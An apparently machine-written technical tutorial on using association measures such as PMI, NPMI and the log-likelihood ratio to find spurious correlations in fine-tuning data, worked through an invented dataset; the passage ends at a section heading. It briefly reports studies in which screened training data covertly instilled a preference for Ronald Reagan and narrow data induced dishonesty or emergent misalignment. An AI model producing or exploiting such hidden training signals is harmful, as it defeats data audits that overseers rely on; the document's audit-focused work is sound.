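# Statistical association measures for finding spurious correlations in fine-tuning data

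## How a fine-tuning dataset becomes a table of concept counts

Statistical association measures are formulas that score how strongly two things are linked, using counts of how often each occurs and how often they occur together. Corpus linguists, who study language through large collections of text, use them to find collocations, which are word combinations such as "hermetically sealed" that occur more often than the frequencies of the separate words would suggest. *Analyzing Co-occurrence Data* (Gries and Durrant, 2020) points to surveys that discuss more than eighty such measures. More recently, researchers have applied some of the same formulas to language model training data to find unintended combinations.

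A language model first trains on a very large and mixed body of text. Fine-tuning is a further, much shorter round of training on a dataset built to teach a particular task or manner. In supervised fine-tuning, each row of the dataset pairs a prompt with the response the model should learn to give. A software firm might fine-tune a general model on a few thousand customer questions, each with the reply its best support staff would write. Much smaller datasets can also change behaviour. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) worked with datasets of about 150 rows in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*.

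Here, a spurious correlation is a link between two properties of the data that holds only because of how the dataset was made. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) created one deliberately by taking a public collection of restaurant reviews and keeping only the positive reviews that mention ambiance and the negative reviews that don't. In the resulting training set of 4,038 reviews, a mention of ambiance perfectly predicted a positive review, and the model learned to predict positive sentiment whenever a review mentioned ambiance.

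Most spurious correlations outside the laboratory arise by accident. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) describes them with a causal graph in which dataset curation is a common cause of the task that the rows demonstrate and some incidental property, such as a tone or a political slant. In one corpus the paper uses, financial advice from Reddit, the answers skew to the political right, although explaining a mortgage doesn't require a political position. The task and the slant appear together, and the rows provide no way to separate them.

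Fine-tuning can cause unintended generalization, which is behaviour outside the task its makers had in mind. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) report that when a user asks Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 5+8=13, it can reply that the equation is incorrect and then give 13 as the correct answer. They suspect that some feature of the question triggers a habit of contradiction that the model picked up in training. They traced habits back to training data in the open model Tülu 3 but studied Claude only through its answers, so their explanation for Claude is an inference. The behaviour can also be much less related to the training data. Ye and colleagues mention a model that took on a 19th-century persona after training on outdated names of birds, and a business-skills dataset that made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest.

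Reading a fine-tuning dataset is an unreliable way to predict what a model will learn from it. Ye and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers to predict which behaviour each of 64 datasets would induce. The researchers were right in 63% of trials, where guessing would give 50%, and a frontier language model was right in 86%. The datasets came from an automated search for effects that readers would not foresee, so people may do better on ordinary data. But no reader, human or artificial, can keep track of how often each of several thousand properties occurs with every other. A computer can count these co-occurrences once somebody has turned the text into countable properties.

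### Words, written attributes and SAE latents

The unit counted is the concept, which is any property that a row of data has or lacks, such as a word, topic, tone or format.

Words are the simplest concepts. A program can list them in seconds, and checking whether a prompt contains "falconry" takes no judgement. Murray and colleagues found that plain keyword searches can sometimes diagnose a failure, particularly one that involves a proper noun or a rare term. Such a search misses a formal tone or a habit of quoting proverbs, because no single word identifies every proverb.

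A language model can write the concepts instead. Murray and colleagues have a model read each row and write ten short attributes of the prompt ("uses formal vocabulary") and ten of the response ("provides code examples"). The model may word the same attribute differently in different rows, such as "informal tone" and "casual register", which would split its count. The researchers therefore convert the attributes into numerical vectors that place similar meanings close together, and sort the prompt attributes into 25,000 clusters, each treated as one concept. They do not cluster the response attributes, because they start from a known failure and search for similar responses. An auditor who wants a full table of counts has to cluster both. Because a list of ten omits most properties of a text, an attribute may be missing even when the text has that property.

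Sparse autoencoders avoid that difficulty by checking every row against the same fixed list. When a language model processes a text, it represents each token (a word or piece of a word) as a long vector of numbers, its activations. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a separate network that re-encodes this vector as a much longer one in which nearly all entries are zero. It computes *a* = σ(W_enc *x* + b_enc) from the activation vector *x*, where σ is a simple nonlinear function. Training adjusts the weights to bring W_dec *a* + b_dec close to *x*, with a penalty that keeps *a* sparse. Each entry of *a* is one SAE latent. This training leads many latents to respond to one recognizable thing each, such as mentions of dogs.

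*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to study datasets instead of models. A "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, processes the text. It need not be the model that wrote the text or the one that will be trained on it. At the reader's fiftieth layer, the SAE gives a value for each of 65,536 latents at every token. For each latent, the highest value across all the tokens determines whether the concept is recorded as present or absent. If a latent for proverbs has the values 0, 0, 4.2 and 1.1 over four tokens, the highest is 4.2, so the concept counts as present. One pass checks the text for all of these concepts, 61,521 of which came with a written description.

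The descriptions can be inaccurate. A language model typically writes each one after comparing only ten passages that activate the latent with ten that do not, so it may fit the rest of the dataset badly. Jiang and colleagues tested this by asking another language model which documents had the described property and comparing its answers with the latent's activity. On chat responses, which resemble the SAE's training data, the match was better with a 70-billion-parameter reader than with an 8-billion-parameter one. On biology abstracts and general text, the larger reader made no significant difference. Latents also miss cases. In feature absorption, the latent for a broad concept stays at zero on texts that a narrower latent already covers, so the count is too low. An auditor does well to treat a description as tentative and to read some of the rows behind a count before relying on it.

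Recording only whether a concept is present in a text discards how often and where it occurs. Longer texts also tend to count as containing more concepts, because they have more room for them.

No list of concepts is complete. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) built training sets from which people and language models had screened out everything related to a chosen target. After training on 8,747 such rows, the open model Qwen3-14B named Ronald Reagan in 98.4% of its answers about a favourite leader, up from 9.4%. Neither a keyword search nor a reading of the data by GPT-4o revealed the risk. A table of counts also cannot reveal a signal that no concept on the auditor's list carries.

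### Building the 2×2 table

Each fine-tuning row has a prompt and a response, and it helps to count the concepts in each separately. Training pushes the model to produce the response when it receives the prompt, so the model can learn a link from a prompt concept to a response concept as a habit. Murray and colleagues report their findings as links of this kind, with a trigger in the query and a behaviour in the response. A link between two prompt concepts, such as mathematics and LaTeX notation, only describes what users ask for.

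Jiang and colleagues likewise mark latents in prompts and responses separately, then look for associations between the two. In a study of OpenAI's models, they found that role-play scenarios in prompts were associated with the personification of objects in responses. They also found that two latents within one document often co-occur because both activate on the same token, so the link is between a piece of text and itself. Separating prompts from responses avoids this problem, because a prompt latent and a response latent cannot activate on the same token. A topic that carries over from question to answer still produces an obvious link.

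Evert (2011) lists three types of co-occurrence between words. In surface co-occurrence, the words stand within a few words of each other; in syntactic co-occurrence, grammar connects them; and in textual co-occurrence, they share a sentence or paragraph. Textual co-occurrence suits fine-tuning data, with the row as the unit of text. A prompt concept and a response concept co-occur when one row contains both.

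Take an invented dataset of 10,000 rows. In 400 of them the prompt mentions a pet, in 150 the response ends with a proverb, and in 120 both are true. Perhaps the person who wrote most of the replies about pets was fond of proverbs. Every row belongs in one of four cells, shown here with the counts that chance would give in brackets:

| | Response ends with a proverb | Response does not | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
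| Prompt mentions a pet | 120 (6) | 280 (394) | 400 |
| Prompt does not | 30 (144) | 9,570 (9,456) | 9,600 |
| Total | 150 | 9,850 | 10,000 |

The joint count is the number of rows in which both concepts occur, here 120. The totals at the edges, such as 400 and 150, are the marginal counts. The rest of the table can be calculated by subtraction from the joint count, those two marginal counts and the number of rows, *n*.

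The expected count is the joint count that chance would give if the two concepts were independent, meaning that the presence of one had no bearing on the presence of the other. Proverbs close 150 of the 10,000 responses. If pets made no difference, the 400 pet prompts would receive proverbs at that same rate, which comes to 400 × 150 / 10,000 = 6. Baroni and Evert, in *Collocations (part 2)*, give the general rule:

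expected count = row total × column total / *n*

The rule also works for the other three cells, using each cell's own row and column totals. Linguists do the same arithmetic on words and grammatical patterns. Gries and Durrant take the verb "regard" and the pattern "[verb] something *as* something". In their corpus of 138,664 constructions, the verb occurs 99 times and the pattern 687 times. They would be expected to occur together 0.49 times by chance, but they occur together 80 times.

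### Why most counts are tiny

A few concepts, such as a polite tone, occur in much of any dataset, but most occur in only a handful of rows. For example, under the scheme of Murray and colleagues, a dataset of 10,000 rows with ten attributes per prompt has 100,000 attributes, so 25,000 clusters would hold four each on average. The typical cluster would hold fewer, because the common concepts take far more than four each. Even two concepts that each occur in four rows would be expected to occur together in only 4 × 4 / 10,000 = 0.0016 rows if they were independent.

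Data are sparser for pairs of concepts than for single concepts. If the response attributes were also grouped into 25,000 clusters, there would be 625 million possible pairs of a prompt concept with a response concept. A row with ten attributes on each side contains at most 100 pairs, so 10,000 rows contain at most a million, and at least 99.8% of the possible pairs never occur. With the 61,521 labelled latents of Jiang and colleagues on each side, there would be about 3.8 billion possible pairs.

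A joint count must be a whole number, so a pair with an expected count of 0.0016 can only be slightly below expectation, at zero, or far above it, at one or more. In any sizeable dataset, a great many unremarkable pairs with tiny expected counts occur once, because every row contains some combination of rare concepts. How a measure treats these pairs largely determines which pairs reach the top of an auditor's list.

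### Four pairs to compare

The invented dataset contains three more pairs besides pets and proverbs, and each poses a different problem for a measure.

| Pair | Prompt concept | Rows | Response concept | Rows | Joint count | Expected count |
|---|---|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One-off pair | "falconry" | 2 | "Esperanto" | 2 | 2 | 0.0004 |
| Artifact pair | mentions a pet | 400 | ends with a proverb | 150 | 120 | 6 |
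| Genre pair | asks for steps | 4,000 | numbered list | 3,000 | 1,900 | 1,200 |
| Constant feature | mentions a pet | 400 | cheerful persona | 10,000 | 400 | 400 |

Subtraction gives the four cells of each 2×2 table:

| Pair | Both concepts | Prompt concept only | Response concept only | Neither |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One-off pair | 2 | 0 | 0 | 9,998 |
| Artifact pair | 120 | 280 | 30 | 9,570 |
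| Genre pair | 1,900 | 2,100 | 1,100 | 4,900 |
| Constant feature | 400 | 0 | 9,600 | 0 |

An auditor wants to find the artifact pair. People who write about their pets don't generally want proverbs, but a model trained on these rows might start to supply them.

In the one-off pair, the word "falconry" occurs in two prompts and "Esperanto" in the two responses to them. A single odd row duplicated by mistake would produce these counts.

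The genre pair has 700 more joint rows than chance would give, but the correlation is not spurious, because people who ask for steps want numbered lists in nearly any collection of text. The four cells alone don't distinguish it from an artifact. Doing that requires knowing how the two concepts are related elsewhere, for instance in a reference corpus, which is a second body of text to compare with the fine-tuning data.

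The constant feature is a cheerful persona in all 10,000 responses. Because every response is cheerful, the joint count of cheerfulness with pet prompts, or with any other prompt concept in the dataset, exactly equals the expected count. The table therefore shows no link, yet the persona could be the most consequential thing the model learns. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues trace emergent misalignment, in which narrow training makes a model misbehave broadly, to a persona that every training example shares.

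### Strength and evidence

An auditor can use such a table to measure both how strong a link is and how hard it is to explain by chance. An effect size measures the strength of the link, whatever the amount of data, while a significance test measures the evidence for it. UCREL, a corpus research centre at Lancaster University, makes this distinction in the guide to its online calculator, which describes significance as how confident one can be that two variables are related.

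The difference between the strength of a link and the evidence for it is easiest to see when the dataset shrinks. Dividing every count for the artifact pair by ten leaves 1,000 rows, with 40 pet prompts, 15 proverbs and 12 rows containing both, compared with an expected count of 0.6. Proverbs still end three in ten replies to pet prompts, so the link is as strong as before. But the evidence for it is weaker, because a lopsided table is more likely to arise by chance when there are fewer rows.

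Gries and Durrant sort the measures by whether their values change when all four cells of the table are multiplied by the same number. A measure that changes mixes frequency with strength, so a middling value may come from a strong link between uncommon concepts or a moderate one between very common ones. The log-likelihood statistic changes, but the odds ratio, which compares the odds of the response concept with and without the prompt concept, stays the same. Oakes, in *Statistical significance for measures of collocation strength*, lists five common measures that are directly related to significance: Fisher's exact test, log-likelihood, chi-squared, and the t- and z-scores. Pointwise mutual information is not one of them, and Oakes uses a computer simulation to calculate confidence limits for it.

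In the invented dataset, the one-off pair has the strongest possible link, since both falconry prompts get Esperanto and no other prompt does, but only two rows support it. The genre pair shows a modest rise, with numbered lists answering 1,900 of the 4,000 requests for steps, compared with 3,000 of all 10,000 prompts. So many rows show this rise that chance is not a plausible explanation. The artifact pair therefore ranks below falconry and Esperanto when the list is sorted by strength, and below steps and numbered lists when it is sorted by evidence.

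## PMI and NPMI, and why they favour rare pairs

Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, divides a pair's joint count by its expected count and takes the logarithm of the result. Church and Hanks, in *Word Association Norms, Mutual Information, and Lexicography* (1990), proposed it as a cheaper way to find associated words than asking people. In an earlier survey, a few thousand people had written down a word in response to each of 200 others. Church and Hanks wanted associations for tens of thousands of words, which a computer could estimate by counting words in news reports. They took the formula from information theory:

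PMI = log₂ [ p(x, y) / (p(x) × p(y)) ] = log₂ (joint count / expected count)

Here p(x) is the share of rows that contain concept x, and p(x, y) is the share that contain both concepts. Multiplying the top and bottom of the first fraction by the number of rows, *n*, gives the second. A PMI of 0 means that two concepts occur together as often as they would by chance, and a negative score means that they do so less often. Each additional point doubles the ratio. Linguists often write MI for the same quantity, although in information theory "mutual information" now usually means an average of PMI over all possible outcomes.

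For pets and proverbs the ratio is 120 / 6 = 20, so PMI is log₂ 20 = 4.32. In *Collocations*, a chapter of their 1999 textbook, Manning and Schütze also write PMI as log₂ [ p(y | x) / p(y) ], where p(y | x) is the share of rows with x that also have y. Proverbs end 30% of the replies to pet prompts and 1.5% of all replies, so the ratio is again 20. This version suits fine-tuning data because it shows how much more common a response concept becomes when the prompt concept is present. The cheerful persona is equally common with and without pets, so its PMI is 0.

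Dividing by the expected count keeps very common words from dominating the list. In 15 million words of news reports, Church and Hanks found a PMI of 10.7 for "doctors" followed within a few words by "nurses", but only 0.96 for "doctor" followed by "with". They offered a very rough rule of thumb that pairs scoring above 3 tend to be interesting, which means a joint count more than eight times the expected count. That rule flags pets and proverbs but not steps and numbered lists, which score 0.66. An auditor would want both of those results, but the rule also flags falconry and Esperanto, a rare pair that scores 12.29.

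### Why the rarest perfect pair scores highest

Suppose that two concepts always occur together, in *c* rows. Each then has a marginal count of *c*, so the expected count is *c* × *c* / *n*. Dividing the joint count *c* by this gives *n* / *c*, and therefore

PMI of a perfect pair = log₂ (*n* / *c*) = −log₂ p(x, y)

In a dataset of *N* rows, a pair with a joint count of *c* can have a PMI of at most log₂(*N*/*c*), because each concept must occur in at least *c* rows, which limits how small the expected count can be. This ceiling drops by 1 each time the joint count doubles. In a dataset of 10,000 rows, it is 13.29 for a joint count of 1, 12.29 for 2, 6.38 for 120 and 1 for 5,000. Among pairs whose concepts always occur together, the rarest therefore scores highest. Manning and Schütze call this the opposite of what a good measure should do, since a higher count means more evidence.

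Rarity also raises the PMI of pairs that don't always occur together. If two concepts occur in four rows each and share one of them, the expected count is 0.0016 and PMI is 9.29, more than twice the score of pets and proverbs. Any two concepts that each occur in 22 rows or fewer will outscore pets and proverbs if they share even one row.

Church and Hanks list things that people drink, based on 44 million words of news reports. "Martinis" comes first with a PMI of 12.6 and a joint count of 3. "Beer" scores 9.9 with 29 occurrences, and "water" scores 7.2 with 43. People do drink martinis, so the top entry is valid, but it rests on only three sentences, which the PMI score doesn't show.

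Scores for such pairs are also unstable. One more shared row raises PMI by 1 point when the joint count was 1, and by about 0.01 when it was 120. Manning and Schütze took ten pairs of adjacent words that occurred exactly once in the first 1,000 documents of a *New York Times* corpus, then scored them again on about 23,000 documents. "Reds survived" dropped from 9.82 to 4.76 and "like offensive" from 6.00 to 0.41, because the individual words turned out to be common. "Marijuana growing", which is arguably a real collocation, occurred five more times and kept a score of 8.04. But more data corrects an inflated score only if the words occur again, and many rare words don't. Six of the ten pairs still had a joint count of 1, and "Schwartz eschews" came first on both lists.

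Plentiful data doesn't remove the problem entirely, because PMI depends on proportions and not on how many rows support them. Manning and Schütze give another example from the English and French records of Canadian parliamentary debates. Of the French sentences containing "chambre", 87% (31,950) were paired with English sentences containing "house", compared with 92% (4,974) of those containing "communes". "Chambre" is the correct translation of "house", while "communes" appears because the House of Commons is the "Chambre de communes". Yet PMI is slightly higher for "communes", at 4.2 against 4.1.

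### Normalised PMI

Since the ceiling depends on the joint count, one remedy is to divide each score by its own ceiling. The result is normalised PMI, or NPMI. IDS Mannheim's *DeReKoVecs*, an online laboratory for word statistics at the Leibniz Institute for the German Language, gives the formula and credits it to Gerlof Bouma (2009):

NPMI = PMI / −log₂ p(x, y)

It is the measure that Jiang and colleagues chose for finding links between SAE latents. Rearranging the formula makes its fixed points easy to see:

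NPMI = log [ p(x) × p(y) ] / log p(x, y) − 1

If the concepts are independent, p(x, y) equals p(x) × p(y), so the fraction is 1 and NPMI is 0. If they always occur together, p(x), p(y) and p(x, y) are equal, so the top of the fraction is twice the bottom and NPMI is 1. As the joint count approaches zero, log p(x, y) falls towards minus infinity, so the fraction approaches 0 and NPMI approaches −1. NPMI is undefined if both concepts occur in every row, because the formula then divides zero by zero.

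| Pair | Joint count | Expected count | PMI | Ceiling for that joint count | NPMI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One-off pair | 2 | 0.0004 | 12.29 | 12.29 | 1.00 |
| Artifact pair | 120 | 6 | 4.32 | 6.38 | 0.68 |
| Genre pair | 1,900 | 1,200 | 0.66 | 2.40 | 0.28 |
| Constant feature | 400 | 400 | 0.00 | 4.64 | 0.00 |

Normalising does help with rare pairs that don't always occur together. Suppose two concepts occur in 20 and 50 rows and share two of them. Their expected count is 0.1, so their joint count is 20 times the expected count. The ratio is the same for pets and proverbs, the artifact pair, so both pairs have a PMI of 4.32. NPMI divides this by 12.29 for the rare pair, which shares only two rows, and by 6.38 for the artifact pair. The rare pair therefore scores 0.35, about half the artifact pair's 0.68.

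A perfect pair has an NPMI of 1 even if it occurs only once. Falconry and Esperanto therefore stay at the top, now tied with every other perfect pair regardless of row count. An auditor who sorts by NPMI sees these pairs first, in arbitrary order, and in a large table chance alone can produce many of them.

Some imperfect pairs also still rank too high under NPMI. Two concepts that occur in four rows each and share one have an NPMI of 0.70, which puts them ahead of pets and proverbs. A dataset of 10,000 rows usually has many concepts this rare. NPMI reduces the problem considerably, since under PMI two concepts sharing one row ranked ahead of pets and proverbs even if they occurred in as many as 22 rows each. But pairs of this kind are the most numerous in the table. The effect also grows with the size of the dataset, so in a million rows two concepts with the same counts would have an NPMI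 of 0.80.

NPMI can also be middling when a prompt feature perfectly predicts the response, even though a model might learn that link. It reaches 1 only if each concept occurs solely with the other. Suppose a dataset has 50 prompts about tax, all of which receive a refusal, and 1,000 refusals overall. The expected count is 5 and PMI is 3.32, but NPMI is only 0.43 because refusals also occur elsewhere.

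### Minimum counts

The simplest fix is to ignore pairs below some joint count. Church and Hanks leave pairs with a joint count of 5 or less out of their main discussion, and describe this threshold as simple but arbitrary. Such a threshold removes falconry and Esperanto, along with all pairs that appear together in only one row.

A floor also removes real artifacts that occupy few rows. In a dataset of 150 rows, like those of Ye and colleagues, five rows are more than 3% of the data. The floor doesn't change the order of the remaining pairs either. A perfect pair with a joint count of 6 passes the floor and scores 10.70, far above pets and proverbs. Manning and Schütze mention a cut-off of 3 but say it "only ameliorates" the underlying problem. An auditor would need a floor of more than 500 rows to put pets and proverbs above every perfect pair on a PMI list, and that floor would remove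 pets and proverbs as well.

### Smoothing, and the search for give-away words

Smoothing adds a constant, *k*, to the counts before computing PMI, so that a handful of occurrences can no longer produce an extreme score. *Pointwise Mutual Information (PMI)*, an appendix to Jurafsky and Martin's textbook on language processing, gives 0.1 to 3 as common values of *k*, but the best-known search for dataset artifacts with PMI used a far larger value.

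Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, examined two datasets for training and testing language models on inference. Each example has a premise, such as "Two dogs are running through a field", and a hypothesis, and the model must decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. Paid workers wrote three hypotheses for each premise. The researchers suspected that the workers took shortcuts and that the wording of a hypothesis would reveal its label.

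To find the words responsible, they computed PMI between each word and each of the three labels, after adding 100 to the raw counts. Such heavy smoothing keeps rare words from scoring as high as common ones. Suppose the three labels are equally common. Without smoothing, a word that occurs once, in a contradiction, has a PMI of log₂ 3 = 1.58 with that label, the highest possible score, and so does a word that occurs 3,000 times, always in contradictions. After adding 100 to the count for each label, the first word has 101 of its 301 occurrences in contradictions, and its PMI falls to 0.01. The second has 3,100 of 3,300 and keeps a PMI of 1.49.

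The words at the top of the smoothed lists made sense. "Nobody", "no" and "nothing" indicated contradictions, since the easiest way to contradict a sentence is to negate it. "Outdoors" and "animal" indicated entailments, because workers replaced specific words with general ones. The instructions for one collection, SNLI, included an example with both "animals" and "outdoors", which may have given workers the idea. Most of these words were still uncommon. In SNLI, the top five contradiction words each occurred in between 0.1% and 3.2% of contradiction hypotheses.

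PMI identified the words but didn't measure how much they mattered. To measure that, Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It chose the right label for 67% of SNLI, compared with 34% for always guessing the most common label, and for about 53% of the other collection, MultiNLI. They then tested three leading inference models, which scored between 84.7% and 86.5% on the full SNLI test set but between 69.4% and 72.7% on the examples that the classifier got wrong.

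The researchers also warn against deleting the offending rows. Removing every contradiction that contains "no" would leave the word mostly in the other two classes, where it would become a new spurious clue to the label. They suggest balancing such words across the labels instead.

Later work used the method to compare ways of collecting data. *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples* (2020) computed word–label PMI on about 3,000 examples from each dataset, to keep the comparison fair. Data from two new collection methods, which used an automatic similarity measure to find sentence pairs, had fewer give-away words, though perhaps only because the premise and hypothesis shared so many words. *IndoNLI* (2021) found higher PMI values in Indonesian examples written by lay people than in those written by experts. The top three contradiction words in the lay data were all negations, compared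 with one of the top three in the expert data.

These studies had only three labels, and the method doesn't carry over directly to a table with thousands of concepts on each side. With 25,000 prompt clusters and 25,000 response clusters, adding even 0.1 to every possible pair would add 62.5 million imaginary co-occurrences to at most a million real ones, so most of the scores would depend mainly on the added constants.

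Adding *k* only to a pair's own joint count and expected count avoids this. With *k* = 1, falconry and Esperanto score log₂ (3 / 1.0004) = 1.58, while pets and proverbs hardly change and rank first at 4.11. The drawback is that the ranking depends on *k*. With *k* = 10, a perfect pair that occurs in five rows scores 0.58 and falls below steps and numbered lists, which score 0.66. The data don't determine the right value, so an auditor has to decide how many rows a pair must occur in before it is worth checking.

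### Discounting

A discount multiplies PMI by a factor that is small for rare pairs and close to 1 for common ones. A widely used version, from Pantel and Lin (2002), is

[joint count / (joint count + 1)] × [smaller marginal count / (smaller marginal count + 1)]

For falconry and Esperanto, the factor is 2/3 × 2/3 = 0.44, which reduces PMI from 12.29 to 5.46, still above the 4.26 for pets and proverbs. Multiplying NPMI by the factor works better here. Falconry and Esperanto then score 0.44 and pets and proverbs 0.67, while the two four-row concepts that share one row drop from 0.70 to 0.28. A perfect pair now needs at least five rows to outrank pets and proverbs. That seems reasonable, but the formula is a rule of thumb and the threshold of five has no theoretical basis.

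*Improving a Fundamental Measure of Lexical Association* (Recchia and Nulty, 2017) compared six such corrections on about three million Wikipedia articles. It checked how closely each score agreed with eight sets of human ratings of how related or similar two words are. Four of the six did worse than plain PMI on more than half of the sets. Pantel and Lin's factor was not among those four, but its gains were small. Its largest improvement raised the correlation from 0.78 to 0.81, when co-occurrence was measured by the number of articles containing both words.

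The other correction that held up raises the count of one word in each pair to the power of 0.75 before turning it into a probability. A word 10,000 times rarer than another then counts as only 1,000 times rarer, which raises the expected count for rare words and lowers their PMI. On the same basis, this correction's largest gain was from 0.50 to 0.58.

These results are only loosely relevant to an audit. The ratings cover word pairs that somebody chose in advance, so they test whether scores are sensible across those pairs, not which pairs come out on top when a computer ranks every pair in a dataset. Recchia and Nulty also found that the counting method affects the scores. When they counted every occurrence of a word instead of recording only whether each article contained it, the correlations for plain PMI rose by an average of 4.9 points.

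### Positive PMI

Positive PMI replaces every negative score with 0. This gives pairs that never occur together a score of 0 instead of minus infinity, and it discards negative scores, which are usually unreliable. Church and Hanks illustrate the problem with two words that each occur ten times per million. If the words were independent, they would occur together once in ten billion, and no corpus at the time was large enough to show that the true rate was lower.

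The same holds for most pairs in a fine-tuning dataset. Two concepts with an expected count of 0.0016 will almost certainly have a joint count of zero, and that zero is uninformative. A zero is informative when the expected count is large. For example, pet prompts and numbered lists would be expected together in 400 × 3,000 / 10,000 = 120 rows. If no row contained both, something about the dataset would have to explain it, and a model might learn not to give pet owners lists. Positive PMI is 0 and NPMI is −1 in both cases, so an auditor who cares about missing combinations has to look separately at zeros with a large expected count. Positive PMI also leaves rare pairs at the top of the list, since their scores are already positive.

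### Raising the joint count to a power

Other corrections give the joint count more weight. MI² squares it before dividing by the expected count, and MI³ cubes it. IDS Mannheim credits both to Béatrice Daille (1994) and writes them with probabilities instead of counts, which shifts all scores by the same amount, so their order doesn't change. Manning and Schütze also describe multiplying PMI by the joint count.

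| Score | One-off pair | Artifact pair | Genre pair | Constant feature |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| PMI | 12.29 | 4.32 | 0.66 | 0.00 |
| MI² | 13.29 | 11.23 | 11.55 | 8.64 |
| MI³ | 14.29 | 18.14 | 22.45 | 17.29 |
| Joint count × PMI | 25 | 519 | 1,260 | 0 |

MI² exactly cancels the advantage that rare perfect pairs have over common ones. A perfect pair in *c* rows has an expected count of *c*² / *n*, so dividing the squared joint count, *c*², by the expected count gives *n* for any *c*. Every perfect pair therefore gets the maximum score, log₂ *n*, which is 13.29 here. Falconry and Esperanto still come first, and pets and proverbs drop to third, behind steps and numbered lists.

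MI³ has the opposite bias and favours frequent pairs. It ranks steps and numbered lists first, and falconry and Esperanto last. Even pets and the cheerful persona, which have no association, score higher than a perfectly associated pair. PMI and NPMI are always zero at independence, but both powers lose this fixed point, so you can't tell from the score whether two concepts occur together more often than chance would give. Multiplying PMI by the joint count keeps the zero, but ranks steps and numbered lists well above pets and proverbs.

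Gries (2022), in *What do (some of) our association measures measure (most)?*, objects to MI² and MI³ on principle. Using nouns that follow the adjectives "fast", "quick", "rapid" and "swift" in the British National Corpus, he found that as the power increased, the scores correlated more with the joint count and less with the log odds ratio, which measures only strength of association. He accepts that MI² is partly justified by how it treats perfect pairs, but prefers to report frequency separately rather than mix it into a measure of association.

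### Does PMI return only rare pairs?

Gries disputes many linguists' description of PMI as a measure that picks out rare combinations. In the data on the four adjectives, PMI hardly varied with the joint count and was almost identical to the log odds ratio. Pairs with a PMI of at least 6 even had a higher average joint count than the rest. PMI can give a frequent pair a high score if the link is strong enough.

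This is compatible with the inflation of rare pairs, because a low joint count allows both very high and very low scores. In the invented dataset, two concepts that share one row score 13.29 if neither occurs anywhere else, and −2 if each occurs in 200 rows. Across all pairs, such extremes can cancel out and leave almost no correlation between PMI and frequency. But an auditor reads only the top of the list, which contains the high scores and none of the low ones, and so favours rare pairs. In Gries's own data, for example, the rare word "sealynx" has the strongest association of all the nouns that follow "fast".

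Gries also shows why a fixed threshold, such as Church and Hanks's score of 3, is a poor filter. It admits "quick advance", which occurs once in the corpus and scores 3.37, but rejects "quick time", which occurs 19 times and scores 2.21. He proposes placing each score within the range that the two words' frequencies allow, which gives 0.23 for "quick advance" and 0.51 for "quick time". But in this example "quick" is the rarer word in both pairs, and the expected counts cancel out. The new scores therefore depend only on the joint counts of 1 and 19, so the adjustment puts frequency back into a score that Gries wants to keep separate from it. Without the adjustment, a threshold of 3 on the invented dataset would admit every pair of concepts that occur together in just one row, as long as neither concept occurs in more than 35 rows.

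## The log-likelihood ratio, and why it favours frequent pairs

Unlike PMI, the log-likelihood ratio (G²) accounts for how many rows support a link. *Accurate Methods for the Statistics of Surprise and Coincidence* (Dunning, 1993) introduced it to the study of word combinations because the significance tests linguists were using were unreliable for rare words.

Those tests, which include the z-score and Pearson's chi-squared test, assume that counts are normally distributed around their expected value. That works well for common events. But a count can't fall below zero, and when the expected count is much smaller than one, the count is almost always zero and the normal curve fits very badly. Dunning calculated the chance of finding a word at least once in 100 words of text. If the word's expected count is 0.1, the true chance is 9.5%, but the normal curve gives 0.22%, which is too small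 by a factor of about 40. At an expected count of 0.01, the factor is more than 10²⁰, so a test based on the normal curve makes an ordinary coincidence look nearly impossible.

Expected counts this small are normal in text. Words that occur less than once in 50,000 words make up 20–30% of English news reports. They include familiar words such as "winter", "meat" and "headache", each of which occurred fewer than five times in Dunning's sample of half a million words.

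Dunning then ranked pairs of adjacent words in a 31,777-word financial text from a Swiss bank. Of the 2,693 pairs, only 11 were common enough for a valid chi-squared test, and all 11 contained "the". Pairs that occurred only once filled most of the top of the chi-squared list, including "poultry farms", "window frames" and the misspelt "sees posibilities". Each scored 31,777, because the chi-squared score of a pair whose words occur only together equals the size of the sample. In the invented dataset, falconry and Esperanto would score 10,000, compared with 2,291 for pets and proverbs, so chi-squared, like PMI, favours rare pairs. When Dunning ranked the same pairs by G², "the Swiss", "can be", "previous year" and "mineral water" came first.

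### Two models of the same rows

G² compares two models of a table. In the pets and proverbs example, the simpler model assumes that 1.5% of responses end with a proverb, whatever the prompt. The other model has two rates, 30% for prompts that mention a pet (120 of 400) and 0.3125% for the rest (30 of 9,600).

Each model gives a probability to the whole sequence of 10,000 responses, which is the product of the probabilities of the individual rows. Statisticians call this the model's likelihood:

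One rate: 0.015¹²⁰⁺³⁰ × 0.985²⁸⁰⁺⁹⁵⁷⁰

Two rates: 0.3¹²⁰ × 0.7²⁸⁰ × 0.003125³⁰ × 0.996875⁹⁵⁷⁰

Both numbers are very small, so it is easier to compare their natural logarithms, −778.8 and −447.3. The model with two rates always fits at least as well, since its two rates can be equal. G² measures how much better it fits and is twice the difference between the logarithms, 2 × 331.5 = 663.

The log-likelihood ratio is doubled for convenience. If the concepts are independent, the doubled value approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, for the one extra rate, so a standard table converts it into a p-value. The comparison with Fisher's exact test covers how accurate that conversion is for rare pairs.

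Grouping the rows by cell gives a simpler formula. Each of the 120 rows with a pet and a proverb has a probability of 0.3 under one model and 0.015 under the other. The ratio is 20, the same as the joint count divided by the expected count. The ratios for the other cells work the same way, so

G² = 2 × the sum over all four cells of [observed count × ln (observed count / expected count)]

For pets and proverbs, the four cells contribute 719, −191, −94 and 229. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so an empty cell needs a convention, and Baroni and Evert set its contribution to zero.

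### The link to mutual information

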